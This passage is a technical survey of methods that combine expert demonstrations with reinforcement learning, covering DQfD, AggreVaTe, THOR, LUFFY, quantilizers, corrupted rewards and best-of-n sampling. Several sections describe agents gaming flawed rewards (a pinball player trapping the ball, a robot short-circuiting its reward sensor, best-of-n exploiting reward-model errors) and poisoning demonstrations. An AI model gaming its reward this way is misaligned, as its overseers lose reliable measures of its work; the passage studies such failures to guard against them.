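Designers can also keep using the demonstrations throughout training, whereas switching stops using the expert at a fixed point. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms store past steps in a *replay buffer* and repeatedly train on samples from it, so designers can put the demonstrations in the buffer before training starts. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that do this and also add an imitation term to the loss. The best known is DQfD (Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations), which Hester and colleagues published in 2018.

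DQfD learns an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s, and then acts on the highest estimate. Demonstrations alone are a poor basis for this, because they contain only the actions the expert took. The estimates for all the other actions are guesses, and a learner that picks the highest number will tend to pick the most optimistic guess. DQfD therefore adds the loss

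max over a of [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

where a_E is the expert's action and m(a) is zero for that action and a fixed margin for every other. Suppose the margin is 1, the expert's action has an estimate of 5, and an action nobody has tried has an estimate of 7. The loss is 7 + 1 − 5 = 3, and it disappears only when the expert's action leads every other by at least 1. The buffer keeps the demonstrations permanently, while newer experience replaces the learner's own older steps.

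This loss keeps favouring the expert's action even after the learner has found a better one. To avoid this, Nair and colleagues (2018), who were training simulated robot arms, applied their imitation loss only in states where the learner estimated that the expert's action was better than its own. How well this filter works depends on how accurate those estimates are.

These methods lack a guarantee like LOKI's. Cheng and colleagues analyse a simpler related method, in which every update is a fixed mixture of a step that improves on the learner's policy and a step that improves on the expert's. Its average performance is at least roughly a weighted average of the expert's performance and the performance of a one-step improvement on the learner. If the learner is still bad, this lower bound can be well below the expert's performance.

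### Using the expert's value estimates

An expert's actions show what to do but not how much worse the alternatives are. AggreVaTe, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2014, gets this information by estimating the expert's value function. The learner then shifts its policy towards the action with the highest estimated value in each state.

If the estimates are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as the expert's. Letting the learner choose the first action and the expert choose the rest can't lower the expected reward, because the expert's action was among the options. The same argument applies when the learner also chooses the second action, then the third, and so on.

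But this is only a one-step improvement, because AggreVaTe scores each action assuming that the expert will make every later choice. Suppose the expert always walks round a building, for a reward of 10. The learner could instead pick up a key, for a reward of −1, and use it to open a door, for a reward of 15. The expert never opens the door, so picking up the key and then handing over to the expert gives a total of 10 − 1 = 9. Since 9 is less than 10, AggreVaTe doesn't pick up the key. It can find any improvement that needs one departure from the expert, but it misses those that need two in a row if the first lowers the total reward by itself.

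Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, get round this by looking further ahead. Their method, THOR, starts from an estimate V̂(s) of the reward the expert would collect from state s, and replaces the reward r for each step with

r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for V̂ at the start, which is the same for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. The new rewards do arrive earlier, though. If we ignore discounting, walking round the building now scores 10 − 10 = 0, picking up the key scores −1, and opening the door scores 15 − 10 = 5. A learner that adds up the new rewards over two steps gets 4 for the key and the door, so it picks up the key.

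THOR adds up rewards over k steps. Setting k to 1 gives AggreVaTe, and setting it to the length of the task gives ordinary reinforcement learning with an altered reward. In between, k determines how much the learner relies on the expert's estimates.

Sun and colleagues calculate how much errors in those estimates can hurt the learner. In their example, the learner chooses at each step between two rows of states, with a penalty of 0 per step in the top row and 1 in the bottom row. The estimates are off by slightly more than 0.5 in each state, which makes the bottom row look slightly better, so a one-step learner always chooses it and incurs the penalty at every step. In general, if the estimates are within ε of the best achievable values, a one-step learner can lose on the order of εγ/(1 − γ), while a k-step learner loses at most on the order of εγᵏ/(1 − γᵏ). With γ = 0.99, the factor multiplying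 ε is 99 for one step, about 9.5 for ten steps and 1.5 for fifty. The second bound assumes that a single policy can be the best over the next k steps from every state.

In Sun and colleagues' tests on simulated robots with continuous controls, THOR did well when k was 20% to 30% of the full horizon, and the one-step version learned very little. But when Cheng and colleagues compared THOR with LOKI, THOR did worse than reinforcement learning without any expert on three walking and hopping tasks. The estimates of the expert's value explained over 97% of the variance on the expert's own data, but the learner went to states the expert had never visited, where the estimates were poor. THOR did surpass the expert on a pendulum task and a reaching task, where the expert's data covered more of the possible states. One difference between the two studies is that Sun and colleagues trained their experts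 until they stopped improving, while Cheng and colleagues stopped training theirs early.

### Replacing an exponential search with a few queries

Amortila, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved in *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets and Linear Value Approximation* that an expert can replace an exponential search in a much wider class of problems than the lock, and may need to answer very few questions.

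One method assumes that the best achievable value of any state is a weighted sum of d known features, so the learner needs to find only d numbers. Even so, in some problems of this kind, any learner without an expert needs exponentially many trials. With roughly d queries to an expert, the method needs a number of trials that is polynomial in d, the horizon and the number of actions. It also assumes that the learner can return to states it has visited before.

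The learner starts with an optimistic guess at the weights. If the guess is right, every state has an action for which the reward plus the value of the next state equals the value of the current state. The learner looks for such an action and takes it. If there is none, the guess is wrong. Without an expert, it would follow only that the true weights satisfy the equation for one of the actions, and the learner would have to keep track of all the possibilities. The expert's choice shows which action it is.

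That equation is linear in the d unknown weights. The current guess violates it, so the equation cannot follow from those the learner already had. After at most d such equations, the learner has found the weights, though noise in the trials adds a logarithmic factor. The learner saves so much because it consults the expert only when its current guess has been proved wrong, and does everything else by trial and error.

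### Staying close to a cloned policy

Many designers have only a file of demonstrations and no expert to query. Tiapkin and colleagues study a common way to use such a file. The learner first clones the expert from N demonstrations. It then searches for the policy π that maximises

expected return − λ · KL(π ‖ clone)

where the KL divergence is the sum over all the steps of a run, and λ sets how much the learner pays for departing from the clone.

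When there are finitely many states, the clone's probability of taking an action in a state is (the number of times the expert took that action there + 1) / (the number of times the expert visited the state + the number of available actions). If the expert turned left on all eight visits to a junction where the only options are left and right, the clone turns left with probability 9/10 and right with probability 1/10. The added counts keep the divergence finite when the learner takes an action the expert never took.

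The performance guarantee takes three steps.

1. The expert's own score is its expected return minus λκ, where κ is the divergence between the expert and the clone.
2. The learner finds a policy whose score is within some tolerance of the highest possible, so its score is at least the expert's minus that tolerance.
3. The penalty is never negative, so the learner's return is at least as high as its score.

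The learner therefore falls short of the best policy by at most the expert's own shortfall, plus the tolerance, plus λκ.

A larger λ makes the search easier. With S states, A actions and horizon H, the number of trials needed for an accuracy of ε is on the order of H⁵S²A/(λε). But a larger λ also makes λκ larger, so the learner can afford it only if κ is small. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that κ shrinks in proportion to SAH/N, which allows λ to grow in proportion to Nε/(SAH). Substituting this gives

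number of trials ≈ H⁶S³A² / (Nε²)

up to logarithmic factors. Twice as many demonstrations halve the number of trials.

The powers of H and S are too large for the bound to predict anything about a real robot, but the dependence on N is informative. The theorem also requires a near-optimal expert, within ε/2 of the best possible return, so it does not cover a mediocre expert whom the learner is supposed to overtake. With such an expert, a large λ keeps the learner near the expert, and a small λ loses most of the saving. LOKI's guarantee allows for a mediocre expert, but it covers only convergence to a local optimum, and LOKI needs an expert it can query.

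### Worked answers, then checked answers

Language models normally learn to reason in two stages. The first is *supervised fine-tuning*, which is behavioural cloning on worked answers, often from a stronger model. The second is reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the final answer.

A common algorithm for the second stage is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, and the update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, like an agent pressing buttons at random on the lock. Some systems keep sampling until they get a correct answer. *Boosting Reinforcement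 Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) reports that this can triple the computation.

Adding the imitation loss to the reinforcement loss can cause the imitation updates to overwhelm the reinforcement updates. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that helps explain this. Cloning is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/π for reproducing the expert's answer, where π is the probability the model gave to that answer. An answer with a probability of 1/2 therefore gets a weight of 2, and one with a probability of 1/100 gets a weight of 100. A strong expert writes many things to which a weaker model gives a low probability, and these get large weights.

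### Putting the expert's answer in the group

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, a method in which the reward determines how much the model imitates. For each problem, the model writes seven answers, and a worked solution from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, is added as the eighth. The rewards for all eight are averaged together.

The expert's solution has less influence on each problem as the model learns to solve it. If the model's own seven answers are all wrong, the average reward is 1/8, so the expert's solution gets an advantage of 0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. The model then learns mostly by copying the expert. If six of its seven answers are right, the average is 7/8, and the expert's solution gets an advantage of 0.125, the same as each of the model's correct answers. If all seven are right, every advantage is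 zero, so the model doesn't change.

In the first version, the update for each of the expert's tokens was proportional to the probability the model already gave it. This avoids the problem with the 1/π weights, but the model hardly learns the steps it was very unlikely to produce itself, which are the ones it most needs. Yan, Li and colleagues reweight the updates with the function x/(x + 0.1). This raises the weight of a token with a probability of 0.01 from 0.01 to 0.083 and lowers that of a token with a probability of 0.5 from 0.5 to 0.14. Without the reweighting, the model learned quickly at first but soon levelled off and ended no better than plain reinforcement learning.

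They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 45,000 problems for which a checker had confirmed DeepSeek-R1's answer. The table below gives average scores on six maths problem sets and on three tests of science and general knowledge, which were not part of the training. Two rows come from a paper on prefix methods, described below, which reuses LUFFY's baseline figures.

| Training | Maths | Other subjects |
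|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Imitation only | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Reward only | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Imitation, then reward | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| Reward loss plus imitation loss | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| UFT | 44.2 | 55.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 |

Adding the imitation and reward losses gave worse results on maths than using either alone. Training on imitation first and then on reward helped on maths, but scored 12.5 points lower than reward alone on the other subjects. Yan, Li and colleagues attribute the lower score to rigid copying in the first stage, which also made the model's answers very long. Because of these long answers, the two-stage method took 1,040 hours of GPU time, compared with 616 for LUFFY.

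The expert mattered more for a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its rewards collapsed to zero when it trained on hard problems with the reward alone, but rose steadily with LUFFY.

### Finishing the expert's solution

Prefix methods give the model the beginning of an expert's solution and let it write the rest. Suppose an agent facing the 20-press lock is given the first 15 presses. It has 2⁵ = 32 combinations left to try, compared with about a million for the whole lock. Once it knows the last five presses, it can be given only the first 14 and has just one new press to find. If it works backwards one press at a time, it needs at most two tries per press, so the number of tries grows in proportion to the length of the lock instead of doubling with every press.

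The agent also has to learn how to begin, because it won't be given the beginning later. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes Prefix-RFT, in which one answer in each group starts with part of the expert's solution and the model writes the rest. The checker scores the result, and the advantage applies to both the expert's part and the model's. If the prefix led to a right answer where the model's other attempts failed, the model becomes more likely to write that prefix itself.

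Prefixes are long at the start of training, and later their length varies from almost nothing to the original maximum. Huang and colleagues also train on only the prefix tokens where the model was most uncertain about what came next. This keeps the expert's text from dominating the updates, as it did when the two losses were simply added.

UFT also starts from an expert's prefix, but imitates the prefix with a small fixed weight whether or not it led to a right answer. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, UFT did slightly worse on maths than training on the reward alone. Jiang and colleagues describe another variant, BREAD, which branches off from points in the expert's solution and needs fewer demonstrations. Other systems choose between imitation and reinforcement learning based on the model's results. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues,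 2026) describes several that imitate on problems the model always fails and use reinforcement learning on those it can sometimes solve.

### How much the demonstrations add

All these gains depend on how well the researchers tuned the baseline, the version trained without demonstrations. Yan, Schwing and Wang report that plain reinforcement learning is much stronger than earlier papers suggested if the learning rate is five times higher. When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math on the same collection of problems with the reward alone, it averaged 39.8 on the six sets of maths problems. Huang and colleagues reported 41.1 for Prefix-RFT on the same model with a worked solution for every problem. The two papers score the tests slightly differently, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of about one point is small for some 46,000 demonstrations. LUFFY's lead of 4.6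 points on the larger model may also be partly due to an undertuned baseline.

Yan, Schwing and Wang then added 128 randomly chosen demonstrations. Their method, FEST, makes the expert's solution more likely and the model's own attempts at the same problem less likely. Both effects weaken as the model comes to favour the expert's solution. The score rose from 39.8 to 42.4, and three other small sets of demonstrations gave scores between 41.2 and 41.7. Imitating the original 128 solutions without the comparison to the model's own attempts raised the score only to 39.9, even though that imitation also faded over time. Pure imitation of so few solutions did too badly for them to include it in the main results.

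With 128 demonstrations, LUFFY scored 37.9, lower than training on the reward alone. This is a harsh test, because LUFFY was designed to have a demonstrated solution to every problem, but it shows that demonstrations can do harm even when both they and the reward are correct.

The timing of demonstrations matters as well as their number. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, treat reinforcement learning as imitation of the model's own successes. If two out of eight answers are correct, the model trains on those two with a weight of 4 each and ignores the rest. The worked solutions and the model's successes then go through the same loss, and the designers only have to choose the proportions. They tested this on logic puzzles with a small model of 124 million parameters. The conventional sequence, with worked solutions first and reinforcement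 learning second, gave better results before reinforcement learning began, but the best mixed version overtook it by the end. The mixed versions also did better on puzzles larger than any in training. At intermediate computing budgets, the conventional sequence was still more accurate.

A model that scores higher after imitation is therefore not necessarily a better starting point for reinforcement learning, because it may have learned to reproduce the expert's solutions but lost the variety it needs to find others.

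### Going beyond what the base policy covers

*Coverage* is how much probability the base policy gives to the behaviour we want it to learn. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and training samples eight attempts each time it reaches that problem. The chance that a group of eight contains a correct answer is 1 − 0.999⁸, or 0.8%, so training will reach the problem about 125 times on average before it has a correct answer to learn from. In 1,024 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 64%, so a model can be likely to solve a problem when given that many attempts, even though reinforcement learning would rarely sample a correct answer.

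Researchers test what reinforcement learning adds by comparing pass@1 with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. If training only makes the model produce its existing good answers more often, pass@1 should rise, but pass@k should change little when k is large. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call this effect of training *policy reshaping*. They distinguish it from *effective support expansion*, which makes useful behaviour reachable in practice when it wasn't before.

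Much of the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning reshapes existing behavior. Yan, Li and colleagues cite 2025 studies that found it mainly amplifies what a model already does. In their own runs, the model trained on reward alone gave almost deterministic answers after about 200 steps, which left little room to find anything new. Their Llama model could not learn from hard problems at all without demonstrations. Yan, Schwing and Wang saw a similar narrowing when they repeatedly included the same 128 problems in reinforcement learning. The average score rose from 39.8 to 40.6, but pass@8 fell from 59.7 to 54.8.

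However, a model can cover a whole solution poorly but each step well. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, too rarely for reinforcement learning to work on it. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the long one 36% of the time without having learned any new kind of step. In the puzzles of Song and colleagues, the demonstrations showed the basic operations, and reinforcement learning required new combinations of them. The mixed models started behind on these combinations and finished ahead, so they made up the difference by practising ones that no demonstration contained.

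This also helps explain how models trained on checked answers have solved open problems in mathematics, for which no expert could have provided a worked solution. The base policy must cover the intermediate steps well enough for some attempts to earn a reward, but it does not have to cover the final result. Demonstrations help most where coverage of the intermediate steps is missing, and less where the model already succeeds occasionally.

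### What the methods need from the learner and the reward

Demonstrations can't supply coverage if the learner can't carry out the expert's steps. A robot that can finish a backflip from halfway, but can't get halfway, would do very well when training started it after a long prefix of the demonstration, and fail when it had to start from the ground. Raising the probability of the expert's first moves doesn't help if the robot's motors are too weak for them. The guarantee for staying near a clone likewise assumes that the clone can come close to the expert's policy. AggreVaTe's value estimates describe what the expert would achieve, which may be more than the learner could.

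All of these methods need the reward to be right. For maths problems with a known answer it nearly is, although a model that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still gets full reward. None of the methods is designed to detect a wrong reward, and combining imitation with reward gives no protection once the reward term outweighs the imitation term.

LUFFY's scheme can even make the learner less likely to do what the expert did. Suppose we use it in the park, where knocking over the bin scores 10 but causes a loss of 50 that the score leaves out. The learner has discovered the bin, so its seven runs score 10 each, while the expert's demonstration takes action 3 and scores 3. The group's average is 73/8 = 9.125, so the demonstration gets an advantage of about −6.1, and the update makes the learner less likely to take action 3.

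## Choosing among demonstrated actions when the reward leaves something out

LUFFY pushed the learner away from the expert's safe route through the park because it treats the reward as correct. Designers who suspect their reward leaves something out can instead restrict the agent to actions the litter collector takes, and stop it from taking any of them much more often than she does. She rarely does serious damage, so the agent will rarely do any either. Carey works out how strongly such an agent can favour high-scoring actions before it loses this protection.

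### The robust reward problem

Carey calls the task a *robust reward problem*. It consists of the available actions, the explicit reward U, the expert's policy π₀, and a set of candidates for the hidden reward I that the designers consider possible. The goal is to find the strategy that does best when an adversary picks the worst I from the set.

If the set contains every conceivable I, the adversary can attach an unlimited loss to anything the agent does. To rule this out, the demonstrations have to be *k-adequate*, which means that the expert's expected hidden loss is at most k:

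Σ π₀(a) · I(a) ≥ −k

In the park, k is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. The condition limits only the average. An accident that causes a loss of 5,000 once in 10,000 runs also contributes 0.5.

### Sampling from the expert's best fraction

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* for problems of this kind while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. A quantilizer ranks the actions by U and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they make up a fraction q of the expert's probability. It then samples from those actions in proportion to the expert's probabilities. If the cut-off falls partway through an action, only the part of that action's probability needed to reach q counts.

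With q = 0.4, the agent in the park keeps action 4 (0.01), action 3 (0.09) and action 2 (0.30), whose probabilities add up to 0.40. Dividing each by 0.4 gives new probabilities of 0.025, 0.225 and 0.75. Setting q to 1 gives pure imitation. When q is close enough to zero, the agent always takes the highest-scoring action the expert ever takes.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the expert, because the quantilizer divides the probabilities it keeps by q and sets the rest to zero. Now suppose hidden reward is never positive, and write L(a) for the hidden loss −I(a). If Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, then

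expected hidden loss = Σ Q(a) · L(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a) · L(a) ≤ k/q

The first inequality requires every L(a) to be zero or more. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, gives the same result as a rule of thumb. The expected loss of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base policy, and the expected loss of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times that of the base policy.

A quantilizer's chance of doing something extreme or unexpected is minuscule only if the expert's own chance is far smaller than q. With q = 0.1, the agent in the park knocks over the bin one time in ten. Some introductions make the method sound safer than this, such as *Explained simply quantilizers*, which calls the chance minuscule.

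The bound also covers only a single choice, so in a long task the agent has to choose a complete policy at once. If it quantilizes separately at every step, the factors multiply. With q = 1/2 and 20 steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as under the expert. If the steps are separate games and the total harm is the sum of the harm in each, the total can still at most double. But some harm comes only from a combination of steps. Each button press on the 20-press lock is ordinary, but if the lock guards something dangerous, completing the sequence does damage that no single press does. MIRI reports that Taylor found quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

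### How much to rely on the reward

The quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q. A smaller q raises both the expected explicit reward and k/q, so the designers have to choose the q that best balances them.

| q | Chance of action 4 | Expected U | k/q | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 50 | −40 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 5 | −1.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.025 | 2.425 | 1.25 | 1.175 |
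| 1 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.5 | 1.07 |

In this park, V equals the guaranteed minimum because all the hidden loss falls on the top-ranked action. The best q is 0.4. Lowering q from 1 to 0.4 shifts probability from the dullest route to better ones, and this gain exceeds the loss from added accidents. Lowering q below 0.4 shifts probability away from action 2, which is safe and reasonably good, and the loss from accidents then exceeds the gain.

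The designers can find this value from U, the expert's probabilities and k, without seeing the hidden column. The hardest of these to get is k. If they believed that k was 0.1, the same calculation would give q = 0.1 and a lower bound of 2.7 on V, but the actual V would be −1.3. If they believed that k was above 0.57, they would do best to imitate. The demonstrations may not help them estimate k, because a recorded accident looks like an excellent run to anyone who sees only that it scored 10.

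An attacker can also exploit the factor of 1/q. Adding 100 demonstrations of action 4 to the file of 1,000 lowers the imitator's V to −2.66. A quantilizer with q = 0.4 trained on the same file takes action 4 a quarter of the time, and its V is −8.3, while its explicit reward rises from 2.4 to 4.2.

### Why no other strategy can guarantee more

Taylor also proved that if hidden reward is never positive, no strategy has a better guarantee than the best quantilizer.

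1. Take any strategy S and find the action it favours most compared with the expert, meaning the one with the largest ratio of S(a) to π₀(a). Call that ratio 1/q.
2. The adversary puts the whole hidden loss on that action. The expert's expected loss is then k, and the strategy's is k/q.
3. A q-quantilizer also loses at most k/q. Among all strategies that multiply no action's probability by more than 1/q, it has the highest explicit reward, because it gives the full factor to the best-scoring actions and nothing to the others.

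Always taking action 3, for example, risks a loss of up to 5.56 and guarantees only that V is at least −2.56. A quantilizer with q = 0.09 has the same limit on its loss but an expected U of 3.78, so it guarantees that V is at least −1.78, which is better but still poor.

If the agent ever takes an action the expert never takes, there is no guarantee, because the adversary can make that action arbitrarily harmful without changing the expert's average harm.

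### When hidden reward can be positive

The proof needs hidden reward to have an upper limit. Carey asks what happens under other assumptions and gets quite different answers.

| What the designers know about I | Strategy with the best guarantee | V is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizing, with q between 0 and 1 | Expected U − k/q − (1 − q)c/q |
| Never below −c, but possibly very high | Whichever is better of always taking the top-scoring action and imitating | Highest U − c, or the expert's expected U − k |
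| No limit either way | Imitating exactly | The expert's expected U − k |

Even small hidden benefits weaken the quantilizer's guarantee. Suppose the collector chats to visitors on her ordinary routes, which is worth 0.5 to the designers but doesn't appear in U. Her average hidden loss can still be 0.5 if the loss from knocking over the bin is 99.5 instead of 50, because the chatting offsets the extra loss. A quantilizer with q = 0.4 then has V = 0.425, less than half of what imitation would achieve. In this park, imitation has the best guarantee once c exceeds 0.07.

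If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, quantilizing is a poor choice. Suppose no action can have a hidden loss above 5. The adversary gives action 1 a hidden reward of 2.5 and every other action a hidden loss of 5. The expert takes action 1 60% of the time, so her average loss is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2.5 = 0.5, as required. The quantilizer with q = 0.4 never takes action 1, so it loses 5 every time and its V is −2.575. A pure maximiser also loses 5, but it earns 10 in visible reward, so its V is 5. The imitator's V is 1.07. With a limit of 50, the maximiser's guarantee would be −40 and imitation would be the better choice.

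If hidden rewards and losses can be any size, any departure from the expert can lead to an arbitrarily large loss. Suppose the expert takes action 1 in 60% of cases and action 2 in 30%, while the agent takes them in 59% and 31%. The adversary picks a large number m, then gives action 1 a hidden reward of m/0.60 and action 2 a hidden loss of m/0.30. These cancel out for the expert, but the agent loses 0.05m on average, and m has no upper limit. Strictly speaking, even a cloned policy has no guarantee, because cloning is never exact.

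The quantilizer's theorem therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the expert does little good that the reward doesn't measure. This may be plausible for a narrow task, but it is harder to believe as an agent's actions have more consequences. MIRI notes that Taylor's quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

### Adding reward and imitation into one score

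A more obvious way to combine the two signals is to add them and take the best action. Consider an agent that always chooses the action with the highest value of

U(a) + λ log π₀(a)

where λ is the weight on imitation. The sign has to be a plus. The logarithm of a probability is negative, and very negative for rare actions, so a minus sign would make the agent seek out whatever the expert hardly ever does.

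With λ = 1, action 4 scores 10 − 4.6 = 5.4 and every other action scores less than 1, so the agent knocks over the bin every time. Increasing λ makes no difference until about 2.2, when the agent switches to action 1, which it also takes at every higher λ. No value of λ makes it take action 2 or action 3.

The worst-case loss is much larger than this. Always choosing one action a raises its probability to 1, so the adversary can make the loss as large as k/π₀(a). If the expert chooses evenly among a million actions and k is 0.5, the loss can be 500,000. A steering angle varies continuously, so the expert's probability of choosing any exact value is zero, and Carey concludes that the loss has no limit.

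Carey gives the same warning about DQfD and about Nair and colleagues' filtered imitation loss, which both combine reward with imitation but aren't designed to handle a wrong reward. A KL penalty on the whole policy avoids this particular problem, because the best policy under such a penalty still randomizes among actions.

### Quantilizers in three simulated games

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. Each quantilizer was trained by behavioural cloning on only the top-scoring fraction q of the demonstrated runs.

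| Task | Demonstrated runs | Explicit reward | What the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reach the finish line quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and move forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | A high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers |

The reinforcement learners exploited all three rewards. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish line, the hopping robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball and let it bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than the reinforcement learners on every task, even though no theorem guaranteed this for Mountain Car or Hopper, where the hidden reward has no upper limit.

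Imitation was harder to beat. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly outperformed it, but those with larger q were not much better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too strong if imitation counts as a baseline.

The pattern is also the opposite of what the theory predicts. Video Pinball is the only one of the three where the theorem applies, because trapping the ball can only lower true performance. One likely reason is that Video Pinball had too little data. A hundredth of its runs is about four demonstrations, compared with about 38 for Hopper. Lowering q in Video Pinball didn't consistently raise the explicit reward, so the trained networks were probably poor approximations of quantilizers. In Hopper, the runs with more forward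 lean were also better runs, so copying them would have helped even without any concern about hidden losses.

### Rewards that are wrong in a few places

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that randomising can also help an agent that has no expert. In the paper's model, every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and the agent observes a reward that may differ from it. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

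If any kind of corruption is possible, an agent can't learn from its observed rewards which actions are good. For every world, there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same numbers. The agent must behave the same way in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to a constant, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. The robot, for example, can't tell whether its false readings come from the shower or from baking cakes.

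Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. An ordinary reward maximiser can still do almost as badly as possible, because the state with the highest reading may be corrupt. A Bayesian agent that knows about the corruption and tries to maximise true reward can do just as badly. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best given the readings, but the same readings could come from a world where that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the agent can lose 0.99 per step compared with the best policy.

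The quantilizing agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. Suppose one of 1,000 states is corrupt. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √0.001 = 0.968, and about 32 states meet it. At most one of those is corrupt, so the agent has at least a 31-in-32 chance of a true reward of 0.968 or more. Its average loss is at most 0.06 per step.

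This guarantee depends on there being few corrupt states, whereas Taylor's depends on the expert rarely taking harmful actions. Both also depend on what the agent randomises over. Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, where all but one of many actions lead to the corrupt state. An agent that occasionally acts at random will nearly always end up there, while one that chooses at random between the two states avoids it half the time. In larger problems the agent has to choose among policies that get their reward from different places, since otherwise the policies may all lead to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues give an algorithm for this but say it is unsuitable for practical use.

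Randomising is their fallback for agents with no better source of information. An agent that can learn about a state's reward from other states, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen about the shower's true reward, can often detect the corruption. If at most m states are corrupt, reports from more than 2m different states are enough to identify the true reward, because correct reports will always be in the majority.

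### Taking the best of n samples

*Best-of-n sampling* is the closest method in common use to a quantilizer. A language model, which serves as the base policy, generates n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any answer by at most n, because an answer can't be selected unless the model draws it at least once in n tries, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Similarly, a quantilizer multiplies the probability of any answer by at most 1/q. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) derives an exact formula for a version of best-of-n with noisy scores, in which an answer's new probability is n times its base probability times a factor of at most 1.

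This is a weak limit if n is large. In the park, best-of-100 knocks over the bin if any of the 100 samples does, which has probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Small values of n don't help either. Best-of-2 has V = 0.97, a little worse than imitation, while a quantilizer with q = 1/2 has V = 1.14. Both at most double the probability of an accident, but the quantilizer takes the dullest route, action 1, only 20% of the time, while best-of-2 takes it whenever both samples are action 1, which is 36% of the time.

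Best-of-n can only return answers that the base policy could have written. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that its chance of finding a rare flaw in the scorer depends on how often the base policy produces answers that exploit it and on how many samples the system draws. The paper also quotes a bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100. If the scorer's error adds the same amount to every answer, best-of-n makes the same choices as it would with the correct scores.

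More samples can make the results worse, and *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) explains when this happens by comparing the highest scores of right and wrong answers. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The right ones have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the wrong ones have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Among answers that score above 1, most are right. Among those that score above 5, wrong ones are about 200 times as common. With few samples, the highest-scoring answer tends to come from the first group, and with very many, from the second, so accuracy rises and then falls. The paper derives a warning sign from the scores alone, so that a system can stop sampling in time. Its early-stopping method is meant for reward models that separate right answers from wrong ones,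 and the paper leaves open how it would work when wrong answers score higher on average.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold and gives a method for tuning n to reach it. In discussing this work, Wahi notes that true reward can instead rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall before it rises.

Suppose the scorer's mean squared error on the base policy's answers is ε². An answer that the base policy gives with probability 1/n can be overrated by ε√n without pushing the error above ε², and n samples will include that answer more than 60% of the time. Jain and colleagues cite a proof that the regret of best-of-n can grow roughly in proportion to ε√n, so a hundred times as many samples can mean about ten times the regret.

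One remedy is to add random noise to each answer's score before picking the highest, which also helps protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. With too little noise, the system exploits the reward model's mistakes, and with too much, it loses the useful information in the scores. In tests with two language models and four reward models on maths and general-knowledge questions, plain best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers without added noise, got worse beyond a certain n, but the noisy versions did not.

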